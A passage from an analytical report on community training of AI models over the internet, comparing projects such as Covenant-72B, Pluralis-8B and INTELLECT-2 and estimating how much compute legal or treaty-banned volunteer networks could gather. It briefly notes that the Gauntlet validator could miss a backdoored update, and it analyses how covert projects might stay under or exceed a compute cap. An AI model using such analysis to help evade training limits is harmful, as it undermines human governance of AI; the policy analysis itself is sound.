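Lidin and colleagues warn that these comparisons are "not fully controlled", because the models differ in their training text, methods and number of tokens. Covenant-72B beat Llama 2 70B on only two of the seven tests, though it used 57% as much compute. Its training text was also better, because developers had learned to select text more effectively since 2023, and this could have hidden a considerable loss from training over the internet. K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters, is a fairer comparison. It was trained conventionally with slightly more compute than Covenant, and won four tests to Covenant's three. These results are good evidence that 20 well-equipped nodes can train a respectable model over the internet, but they cannot show how much compute the method wasted.

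The chat version's results were also mixed. It scored higher than K2's chat model on a test of following instructions (64.7 against 45.5) but lower on school mathematics problems (63.9 against 79.0).

#### How Gauntlet scores strangers

An open run has to deal with participants who are careless, lazy or hostile. Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet, in which a program called the validator decides whose updates to accept:

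1. Each node gets its own portion of the training text, trains on it and uploads a compressed update.
2. The validator runs quick checks on every update, such as whether the node is still working from the current version of the model.
3. For some of the nodes, it measures the model's loss on a small sample of text before and after applying the update. The more the loss falls, the higher the score.
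4. It compares the improvement on the node's assigned text with the improvement on other text. If the update helps more with the other text, the node gets a negative score, because it may have copied someone else's work.
5. It combines these results with a long-term ranking of the nodes and chooses up to 20 updates. All nodes download the chosen updates and apply them.

Suppose a node's update lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.496 on its assigned text and to 2.499 on other text. Honest training should lower the loss more on the assigned text, as it does here. If the results were reversed, the node would lose points even though its update improved the model.

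The system rescales the updates before averaging them so that no participant can dominate the result by sending a very large one. Participants earn cryptocurrency tokens through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work. The rewards attract slightly more nodes than the run needs, so a replacement is usually ready when one leaves.

Gauntlet mainly tests whether an update helps the model predict text, so it could miss an update that also teaches the model to misbehave in response to a rare phrase.

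### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis ran its first public project in 2025, with a 7.5-billion-parameter model. Its second, Pluralis-8B, was smaller than Covenant-72B in every respect except the number of people involved. Avraham and colleagues counted 330 contributor nodes belonging to 176 operators between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, including those that left and rejoined. When a large group left at once about two-thirds of the way through, the training loss rose briefly and then recovered without intervention.

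Pluralis received requests to join from computers at 612 internet addresses and admitted 208, typically after a wait of about six hours. It capped contributors at 60 at a time, partly because copies of the model are harder to keep alike when there are more of them.

To test the system under difficult conditions, Pluralis excluded most data-centre chips but allowed the L40S, which is similar to a card sold for workstations. But few contributors seem to have used ordinary home computers. The median node had 504 gigabytes of RAM, compared with the usual 32 or 64 in a gaming computer, and a download speed of 703 Mbps. Many nodes were probably rented or professional servers. From late May to late June, the L40S rose from 29% to 35% of connected nodes, while the RTX 4090, a gaming card, fell from 32% to 9%.

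The run was 63% as efficient as a centralized H100 run, which is respectable for such a varied collection of machines, but Pluralis's own machines did much of the work. Its computers for the first and last stages alone had 30% of the run's rated computing power. If its machines in the middle stages were as powerful as those, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the total.

Avraham and colleagues judged Pluralis-8B by its training loss because they wanted to test the system, not build a leading model. They had set the learning schedule for 154,900 updates, or about 1.3 trillion tokens, but the run ended after 60,000 updates and 500 billion tokens. A finished run would probably have produced a better model. Pluralis-8B is therefore better evidence about managing unreliable volunteers than about how capable a model such volunteers could train.

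### INTELLECT-2

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) spent two weeks using reinforcement learning to improve QwQ-32B, an already good reasoning model from Alibaba. Volunteers' computers generated answers to 285,000 mathematics and programming problems, and a cluster controlled by Prime Intellect updated the model.

The gains were small. In Prime Intellect's tests, the score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question American mathematics competition, rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, which is less than one extra correct answer. A programming score rose from 66.1% to 67.8%, while a score for following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. The team had also hoped to teach the model to think for a requested number of tokens, but the runs were too short for it to learn to do this precisely.

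The modest result may have had more to do with the starting model than with the volunteers. In smaller tests, Jaghouar and colleagues found that training on answers from a version of the model up to four steps old did no harm. But QwQ-32B was less stable in training than another model built on the same base, and they suspected this was because Alibaba had already trained it with reinforcement learning. If each round of reinforcement learning makes the next one harder, communities that could only keep improving old weights would get less and less from it.

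The run was also small. If its answers averaged 10,000 tokens, it used at most 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half of the MIRI agreement's cap for post-training. Each training step used 4,096 answers. Updating the model on them took about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, and generating them on volunteers' computers took about 4.5 times as much. Each step lasted at least 22 minutes, so at most about 900 steps fit in the two weeks.

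Checking strangers' work was easier than in Covenant-72B because there was a definite right way to do the work. Each volunteer's computer had to run the specified model on problems the system chose and send a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer. A trusted computer could check the fingerprint up to 100 times faster than the volunteer's computer had written the answer, because it could process the finished text all at once. The system removed anyone whose work failed the checks.

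### How independent the projects were

Outside participants supplied much of the computing power, but the companies' employees designed the models, chose the training text, wrote most of the software and stepped in when training went wrong. In the two largest runs with known hardware, INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, each participant had to provide at least one data-centre server, which few individuals could afford to buy. Most participants in these two runs must therefore have been companies, investors in cryptocurrency projects or people renting from a cloud provider.

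All the projects depended on central services. Covenant-72B's nodes exchanged updates through cloud storage owned by Cloudflare, an American internet company. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, training would have stopped until the organizers arranged storage elsewhere.

For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect ran the servers that distributed the model, gave out work and checked the answers. A volunteer's computer registered and then waited for an invitation. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledged that the servers for finding and directing volunteers were possible single points of failure, and planned to replace them with a system in which the nodes organize themselves.

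Pluralis controlled admission through a server called the Authorizer. The server checked each applicant's hardware and connection, confirmed that their software was unmodified and assigned them part of the model. It then issued a digital pass that other nodes could verify on their own. Because the passes expired quickly, Pluralis could expel participants by refusing to renew their pass, and the network would have broken up if the server had gone offline for long. Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless but also write that it "was not decentralized". It was permissionless only in that Pluralis accepted strangers who met its technical requirements.

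Participants' motives differed too. Covenant's participants earned tokens, and some would presumably leave if the tokens lost their value. Pluralis gave its contributors a score and a public ranking.

Some of this dependence may be temporary. Prime Intellect and Pluralis have published their training software, and Avraham and colleagues say that Pluralis's two basic programs are enough to train a model without the Authorizer or the monitoring services. A group with skilled engineers could try to run the system on its own. It would still need people to choose the text, find money for a few reliable servers and respond when something broke, and all five projects relied on a company for this.

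### What the organizations did next

Prime Intellect has moved towards centralized training. Its next model, INTELLECT-3, came from a larger post-training project that it ran in a single cluster in 2025. Epoch AI thinks the project's success will make larger reinforcement learning runs over the internet easier. It also suggests that Prime Intellect preferred a data centre once it could afford one.

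Prime Intellect has since raised $130 million from investors that include the venture arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell, according to Intel Capital's *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, also invested. The company now trains and serves models on racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In June 2026 it joined Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that build open models and that also includes Nous Research, the developer of Consilience. In its announcement, Prime Intellect (2026) wrote that "the hard part isn't pretraining anymore" but turning a base model into a useful agent. Neither company looks likely to organize training in defiance of a treaty, and Prime Intellect's work now depends on chips that a treaty would control.

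In April 2026, the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organizations, launched Project Tapestry to help institutions and countries train advanced open models together while each keeps control of its own data. Its chief science advisor is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who formerly led AI research at Meta. About 30 people attended a planning workshop in Paris in May, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026). BharatGen, an Indian AI project, later agreed to anchor India's part.

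The project completed its first trial on 1 September. AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that four sites, including BharatGen and Monash University in Australia, trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights, while the training data stayed where it was. The organizers call this "a first result, not a finished answer" and say they have also published the unfavorable findings.

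Tapestry is closer to distributed training than to community training, since its participants are established institutions at known locations. It could be a more durable source of open models than a network of volunteers, because universities and national projects have salaried staff and public funding. But these institutions answer to governments, so they could join a training run above a treaty's cap only if their countries stayed outside the treaty or chose not to enforce it.

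## How much computing power communities could gather

Existing training methods could probably support larger runs than any community has organized. Organizers would still have to find the hardware, and owners willing to leave it running for months.

### The growth forecast

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest community training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. These runs still used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, a leading model from xAI. Compute for frontier models was growing about fivefold a year, so community training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch doubted that community projects could keep finding enough hardware, and thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade.

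The 20-fold annual growth rate is largely due to a tiny starting point. Dividing the compute of the 2025 runs by 600,000 gives at most 10^18 FLOP, which one modern gaming card could perform overnight. Growth has since been much slower. Covenant-72B, which its developers announced in March 2026, used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which finished in November 2024. That is growth of about fivefold a year, no faster than the growth in compute for frontier models. If compute had grown 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, a community would have finished a run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by early December 2026, and none appears to have done so.

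Pluralis-8B, later in 2026, was much smaller. The compute used by another project that summer is harder to measure because its developers give no figure. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day competition held on the same part of the Bittensor network that had hosted Covenant-72B. Participants privately trained the current best model further and submitted their versions. A new version replaced the current best if it predicted text better by a set margin. Training a model of its size, 8.6 billion parameters, on 4 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Participants may have used more than that in total, but only 203 of 2,163 challenges to the current best model succeeded, so much of their work never reached the final model.

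Community training may have fallen further behind the frontier since Epoch AI made its forecast. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, roughly 1,000 times Covenant-72B. But developers rarely publish their training compute, and in November Epoch AI still estimated that frontier training compute was growing fivefold a year. On that trend, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, some 10,000 times Covenant-72B.

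### Folding@home

To estimate how far community training could grow, Epoch looked at other projects that had pooled many people's computers. The largest volunteer project was Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move. At its peak in 2020 it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Over 100 days, that speed would give:

2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

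Folding@home was about 40 times as fast as the network that trained Covenant-72B, which averaged about 6 × 10^16 FLOP per second over its three-month run. Epoch put the Covenant network's speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, which would make Folding@home less than three times as fast, but at that speed the run would have taken only six days.

Folding@home's peak lasted less than 100 days. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, describes an earlier reading of 1.2 × 10^18 as a temporary peak and notes that volunteer networks normally have much less capacity. Long works at Pluralis and argues for community training, so this is a concession. People joined during the first months of the pandemic, when Folding@home was simulating the coronavirus's proteins and many of them were stuck at home. They got points and team rankings, but no money. A training project would need a cause with similar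 appeal, and few causes have held that much attention for long.

The work was also easier to share because each computer simulated its own piece of the problem and rarely had to wait for another. If the same machines had reached only 22% of that speed in training, the 100-day total would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. But graphics cards have become much faster. A top gaming card in 2020 performed about 1.3 × 10^13 ordinary 32-bit operations per second, while one from 2022 performs about twelve times as many in the 16-bit arithmetic used for training. A similar turnout today could therefore exceed Epoch's 2 × 10^25.

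### Bitcoin and Ethereum

Epoch's higher comparison is with the bitcoin network. Epoch multiplied the network's speed by the cost of building each unit of mining capacity, and estimated that all of that capacity would cost about $30 billion to build. The same money would buy an AI data centre drawing about a gigawatt, which could train a model using about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Long compares networks by power instead. Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, 10 gigawatts of AI hardware could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, so 17 gigawatts could perform almost 9 × 10^28. That is about 30 times the estimate based on money, mainly because AI hardware costs far more per watt than mining machines. Money is the better measure because someone would have to buy the AI hardware. Bitcoin mining machines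 could not do this training, since their chips can do almost nothing except mine.

Miners bought those machines to make a profit. At a price of $100,000 per bitcoin, they would earn about $16 billion a year from new coins alone. They keep their machines on as long as their income covers the electricity, and that income has sustained the industry for well over a decade. A community that gives its model away has no comparable income. Anyone willing to spend $30 billion on training would also get more from one data centre than from thousands of scattered sites.

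Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, is a closer comparison because people mined it on gaming cards. In 2022 its network performed about 10^15 mining calculations per second. At 60 to 100 million per card, that is equivalent to 10 to 17 million cards. Most had too little memory for the training methods Pluralis used, but the number shows how many people will lend a graphics card for money. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. Some miners moved to smaller currencies, but mining these could not bring in enough money for all of them, and many sold their cards.

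Bittensor's payments for AI training are on a much smaller scale. Covenant AI left the network on 10 April 2026 in a dispute over governance, and the network's token fell about 15% in price, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the plan that followed. That summer, the same part of the network produced Teutonic-I, which has fewer than 10 billion parameters. Payments kept some participants after the organizers left, but they did not lead to a larger training run.

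From these comparisons, Epoch concluded that the networks of 2025 could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and could train with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute if runs were also longer. It thought rapid growth could therefore last three to six years. But if compute grew 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Epoch's longer period makes sense only if the hardware available to communities also grows about fivefold a year.

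### Ten thousand gaming cards

A more modest project might recruit 10,000 people with one good gaming card each. Its total compute depends on the number of cards, their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve in training (their utilization) and the length of the run:

10,000 × 1.65 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.22 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

The speed is Nvidia's figure for the RTX 4090 in 16-bit arithmetic, with results added up at 32-bit precision. Nvidia also advertises much higher speeds, which assume lower precision or models with many zeros. The 22% comes from Pluralis-8B, whose machines had a combined peak of about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per second. In 40 days they could have performed 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but they performed 3.08 × 10^22. Avraham and colleagues measured between 19% and 22% in the stages where most contributors worked. A network of 10,000 cards might do worse,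 since Pluralis supplied over half the computing power in its run.

Epoch's sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes would make this project equivalent to a conventional run of about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. But Epoch derived the penalty from DiLoCo experiments in which every node held a complete copy of the model, and an RTX 4090 has too little memory to hold a large model. With pipeline parallelism, 50 cards might share each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, so the network would have 200 copies. Epoch's trend gives a penalty of about 2.8 for 200 copies, which raises the conventional equivalent to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Nobody has measured the penalty for a pipeline of this size, and the signals between cards would need compression, which might reduce quality further.

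A computer with one of these cards draws perhaps 600 watts. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it for 100 days would cost its owner about $216, or $2.2 million across the whole project. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, about 370 H100s in one building could do the same 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Renting them at $2.50 an hour each would also cost about $2.2 million, with no penalty for training over the internet. Even if the H100s ran at half the assumed rate, a community would save little by using gaming cards unless the law or a shortage kept it from renting data-centre chips.

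### The stock of usable chips

The world as a whole has no shortage of hardware. Epoch AI counted AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon with computing power equal to 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Its *Data Insights* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. If that rate continued, the total would reach the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026.

Communities can use very little of the world's AI computing power. Five large technology companies held about 71% of it at the end of 2025. Many of their chips were available to rent, and Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together used less than half of the world total. But other customers pay for chips too, and owners who lend idle chips to a community usually want them back when a paying customer appears. Communities are therefore limited more by money than by the number of chips.

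A rich donor can remove that limit. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open project that received computing power in a single gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token, and the organizers planned to train it on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December. That training would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. As long as such runs are legal, an open project with a good reputation may do better to look for a donor than to recruit thousands of strangers.

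#### Gaming cards

No official count of gaming cards exists. The best public evidence is a survey by Valve, whose Steam store sells most PC games. In 2025, about 1% of the surveyed computers had an RTX 4090. Valve's last reported figure for monthly players, 132 million in 2021, suggests there are about 1.3 million of these cards. Adding other models with at least 24 gigabytes of memory brings the total to perhaps 2 to 3 million. This estimate is rough because the survey is voluntary and misses cards that people bought for work.

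If 2.5 million cards were all as fast as an RTX 4090, they would have the computing power of about 420,000 H100s. A single data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana has the power of about 700,000. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so gaming cards are becoming a smaller part of the total. The cards could still support a large community run, since the example with 10,000 cards would need fewer than one in every 200 of them.

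#### How many owners would take part

Pluralis-8B offers the best evidence of demand. Applications for its 60 places came from 612 internet addresses. A tenth of the applicants who eventually got in had waited at least two days, and one had waited 11 days, but half of those who never got in stopped trying within eight minutes. A network of 10,000 cards would need about 16 times as many machines as there were addresses.

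The network would also have to keep replacing machines that drop out. Pluralis's run had about 60 places and 669 arrivals over five weeks, so the average connection lasted about three days. Close to a tenth of that time went to catching up with the other machines. Many people came back after leaving, and the run used 330 contributor machines in all. At that ratio of machines to places, a network with 10,000 places would need more than 50,000 machines over five weeks. It would probably need fewer without a cap on places, because a machine that dropped out could return at once instead of waiting its turn.

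### How a treaty would change the supply

A treaty would first remove rented data-centre chips, which community projects rely on more than their name suggests. Covenant-72B ran entirely on data-centre servers, and about 45% of Pluralis's contributor machines had professional cards instead of gaming cards. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* points out that cloud companies already record how much their customers use, and could share those records to catch someone who splits a large run among several of them. But the article is about frontier models, which only about a dozen companies have the data centres to train. A run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP needs only a few hundred H100s, which many more companies could rent out. Governments would therefore also have to supervise small cloud companies, for instance through a chip registry like the one MIRI proposes.

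Limits on chip sales would take longer to have an effect. AI chips have delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, so a legal project can expect its members to have better hardware every year. A project that could not buy new AI chips would depend on what people already owned. The drafts would not stop shops from selling single gaming cards, but governments could restrict those too. In 2023 the United States began requiring a licence to export the RTX 4090 to China. Without new sales, the 2 to 3 million cards already in use would probably decline slowly in number over several years as they broke.

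Payments would be much easier to disrupt. Most people buy and sell tokens through licensed exchanges that check their customers' identities. These exchanges would have a strong reason to drop a token that rewarded illegal training, and participants would then struggle to turn it into money. Covert bitcoin miners in China do not have this problem, because they earn a currency that is legal in most of the world. A project could pay its participants in bitcoin instead, but someone would first have to donate the bitcoin.

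If the payments stopped, electricity would cost the same, but participants would have to pay for it themselves. For most people who own a $2,000 graphics card, $216 over 100 days is not a serious obstacle, though the expense would matter more to someone running 50 cards.

Willingness to break the law is the hardest input to estimate, because nobody has yet run an illegal training project of this kind. After China banned bitcoin mining, slightly less than a third of the country's share of global mining survived or returned, but those miners were making money. A few hundred unpaid volunteers saved Civitai's deleted models, but storing files takes much less effort than training.

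People also have little selfish reason to join. One card among 10,000 barely affects the result, and anyone can download the finished model without having helped to train it. When taking part is legal, curiosity and a place in the rankings may be enough. Under a ban, each participant would risk a fine or the loss of an expensive computer for a tiny contribution. Organizers would also have trouble recruiting, because they could not advertise widely without reaching the police. The ban might motivate some people to join because they believe governments should not control AI. This could sustain a committed group of hundreds or a few thousand, but a project the size of Folding@home seems unlikely.

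### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimates below assume that, in the middle and high cases, a banned project would attract about a tenth as many cards as a legal one. That fraction is a judgement based loosely on the Chinese miners and lowered because volunteers would not profit. Except in the first row, each card is an RTX 4090 that runs for 100 days at 22% utilization. The last column applies Epoch's penalty. Where it gives a range, the lower figure assumes one copy of the model per card and the higher figure assumes one copy per 50 cards.

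| Project | Hardware | Total FLOP | Conventional equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, low | Another run like Covenant-72B | 5 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Legal, middle | 10,000 gaming cards | 3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 to 1 × 10^24 |
| Legal, high | 100,000 gaming cards | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^24 |
| Banned, low | 100 gaming cards | 3 × 10^22 | 1 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^22 |
| Banned, middle | 1,000 gaming cards | 3 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 |
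| Banned, high | 10,000 gaming cards | 3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 to 1 × 10^24 |

A legal project could also reach the middle estimate with about 100 servers like those in Covenant's run, which would supply as much compute as 10,000 gaming cards. Investors in a token might well pay for that many. The high estimate would take about 4% of all suitable gaming cards and public enthusiasm like that of 2020. The range excludes Bitcoin's 3 × 10^27 because a project that needed tens of billions of dollars and industrial sites would no longer be a community project in any useful sense.

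The estimates for the banned case are for a treaty that nearly every country joins and enforces. If several large countries stayed out, people there could take part openly, and the estimates for the legal case would apply to that smaller population. Under a strict treaty, the low case could be zero, since even a hundred willing owners would need a few skilled organizers prepared to take a greater risk than anyone else.

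The MIRI agreement caps total FLOP, with no allowance for inefficient training methods. In 100 days, about 32 of these cards would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and about 3,200 would reach the ban at 10^24. A smaller group could also run for longer. If their owners kept them running for a full year, 1,000 cards could perform 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly above the ban. Epoch AI finds that runs of more than about nine months are usually a mistake, because developers who wait can start later with better chips and methods. A treaty that slowed progress in both would weaken that reason to stop.

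## How capable the resulting models could be

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 six months later. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, GPT-5 used about a sixth of GPT-4.5's training compute, yet it was clearly the better model. Knowing that a community could gather 3 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore only part of what we need to estimate what its model could do.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, GPT-4.5 scores 138 and GPT-5 scores 150. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The best score therefore rose 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, or about 19 points a year. Small differences mean little, since Epoch's score for GPT-6 Astra changed from 166 in September to 169 in October.

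### What else determines capability

Models that one developer trained in much the same way suggest roughly how much compute alone raises scores. Meta's largest Llama 2 model took almost ten times as much compute as the smallest and scores 15 points higher. In the Llama 3.1 family, 32 times as much compute added 13.5 points, or about 9 for each tenfold increase. Ten points per tenfold increase is a reasonable working estimate. At that rate, Epoch's sixfold penalty for training across 10,000 nodes would lower a model's score by about 8 points. Frontier compute has been growing fivefold a year, which would account for only 7 of the 19 points that the best models gain each year.

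Data can matter more than compute. Epoch AI estimated from the developers' own test results that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model that Alibaba trained at around the same time with a similar amount of compute. But Microsoft's phi-3-mini, released half a year earlier, scores 117 and took only slightly more compute than INTELLECT-1. Microsoft trained it on carefully filtered web pages and text written by larger models. By the working figure, INTELLECT-1's developers would have needed about 80 times as much compute to close the gap. The scores may overstate that gap, because training on text that resembles exam questions raises test scores more than usefulness.

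Post-training explains much of the recent progress. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn it into the reasoning model R1, which scored 140 a month later. Another descendant, V3.2, reached 146 by the end of 2025, though total compute had risen only from 3.3 × 10^24 to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Reasoning models also use more computing power each time someone runs them, because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. One analysis in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* finds that, at least on some benchmarks, they were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. An operator can use still more computing power by letting a model attempt a task many times, and a cap on training compute does not count the power used in either case.

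### How quickly training gets cheaper

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Current estimates of this yearly reduction range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Time to a tenfold saving | Time to a hundredfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
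| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The estimates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the training data and model size fixed, which leaves out most of what Microsoft did with phi-3-mini. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running open models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware, so it is only indirect evidence about training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, also counts better data and post-training. Its tenfold figure is a best guess, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

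MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each of a series of capability levels. This method selects record-setting models, and the final figure depends on the weight the author gave each level. Many of these models also learn from larger ones, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the compute. Distillation does save compute, but only after someone has trained the larger model.

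The broader measures are more relevant to an open-model community than Gundlach's, because the community would be trying to reach levels that others have already reached and could learn from their published models. But it might not achieve the average rate, because much depends on who does the training. DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, used 10^24 FLOP and scores 124, only 2 points below the original GPT-4, which used 21 times as much. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released two months later, used slightly more compute than DeepSeek-V2 but scores 116.

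### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch put the average lag of open models at four months, or 8 ECI points, for the period since January. It had been about three months the previous October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If the lag was still four months in November, the best open models would score in the low 160s.

Other tests show open models further behind. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months where the questions are public but 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers may tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private ones are probably a better guide to ordinary use. Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports, and the open models struggled even with the well-defined tasks (Mantell and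 Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single distance because it differs from one skill to another.

A lag measured in months can also understate the gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and finds that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. But the best closed model had by then scored 60, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

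These lags describe what large companies, most of them Chinese, have chosen to publish. Community training runs are much further behind.

### Where the community runs stand

The scores below are from Epoch AI, except for Covenant-72B's range, which is a rough inference from tests run by Lidin and colleagues. Covenant-72B scored close to Llama 2 70B on those tests.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
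|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 6 × 10^22 | About 98 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 110 to 115 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8 × 10^23 | 113 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 9 × 10^23 | 131 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 124 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 116 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 123 |
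| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |

Covenant-72B is about as capable as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a successor to the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and scores about 60 points below the November 2026 record. Google's Gemma 2 9B, from June 2024, was trained with slightly less compute and scores 120. Covenant-72B therefore scores perhaps 5 to 10 points lower than good practice from two years earlier would have achieved with similar compute. Training over the internet probably explains some of the gap, and weaker data the rest.

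INTELLECT-2 would score far above both community-trained models, probably in the upper 130s, because its starting model does almost as well as DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics. Alibaba supplied nearly all of INTELLECT-2's capability through that starting model.

The models in the table with about 10^24 FLOP score between 116 and 131, but all of them date from 2024. A newer one suggests what the same compute can do now. Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token and scores 145. Epoch gives no compute figure for it. Its figure for an earlier Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B, implies about 36 trillion training tokens, and with the same amount of text Qwen 3.5 Flash would have taken:

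6 × 3 × 10^9 × 36 × 10^12 ≈ 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is below the MIRI agreement's cap for new models, and the model's score is one that the best closed models first reached in March 2025. But Alibaba had larger models to learn from, a big post-training team and years of practice. Its post-training may also have added a good deal to the total.

Models from 2024 trained with around 10^25 FLOP score in the 120s, while those from late 2025 and early 2026 trained with similar compute score between 145 and 148. One of the newer models, Kimi K2.5, scores only 2 points below GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the compute.

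### Three ways to a capable open model

Under a treaty, a community might train a model from scratch or improve weights that were already public, while a laboratory that had moved to a non-party state could train in a data centre there. The table compares the estimated score for each route with the record score of 174. The estimates are judgements based on existing models, and any could be off by 10 points.

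| | Community model from scratch | Community post-training of public weights | Relocated laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Equivalent to 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Up to 10^23 FLOP, added to a model that took perhaps 10^25 or more | About 10^25 FLOP |
| Nearest existing model | Covenant-72B with ordinary data; Phi-4 with very good data | GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 | Kimi K2.5 |
| Likely ECI | 110 to 130 | 160 to 165 | 145 to 160 |
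| Gap to the frontier | 45 to 65 points, or 2.5 to 4 years | About 10 points, or 4 to 7 months; nearer 10 months on private tests | 15 to 30 points, or 9 to 20 months |
| Main uncertainty | Whether volunteers can match a company's data and post-training | Whether they have the hardware and skill to improve such large models | Whether it can get chips and keep experienced staff |

The upper estimate for a relocated laboratory assumes that its post-training matches that of the best Chinese companies. Even then, its model would be no better than those anyone can already download, so the laboratory would have little reason to train one from scratch. It could instead train the best public model further on its own chips, and no cap would apply outside the treaty.

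For the first few years, the most capable open model would most likely be a modified version of one that a large company released before the treaty.

### Improving weights that are already public

A community that starts from GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 benefits from a training run it could never have carried out itself, and needs much less compute. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the MIRI agreement's post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP would let a group train a similar model on about 450 billion tokens. A thousand gaming cards could supply three times the cap in 100 days. Reinforcement learning would reach the cap faster, because the model also has to generate the answers it learns from.

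It is less clear how much the group would gain. DeepSeek improved its score by 13 points within a year, but it started from V3, which had little training in long reasoning, so the largest gain was still available. The companies behind the strongest open models of 2026 have already given them that training. A community building on those models might gain as little as INTELLECT-2 did. Meta similarly gained only 2 points when it used an older kind of post-training to revise the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as Llama 3.3.

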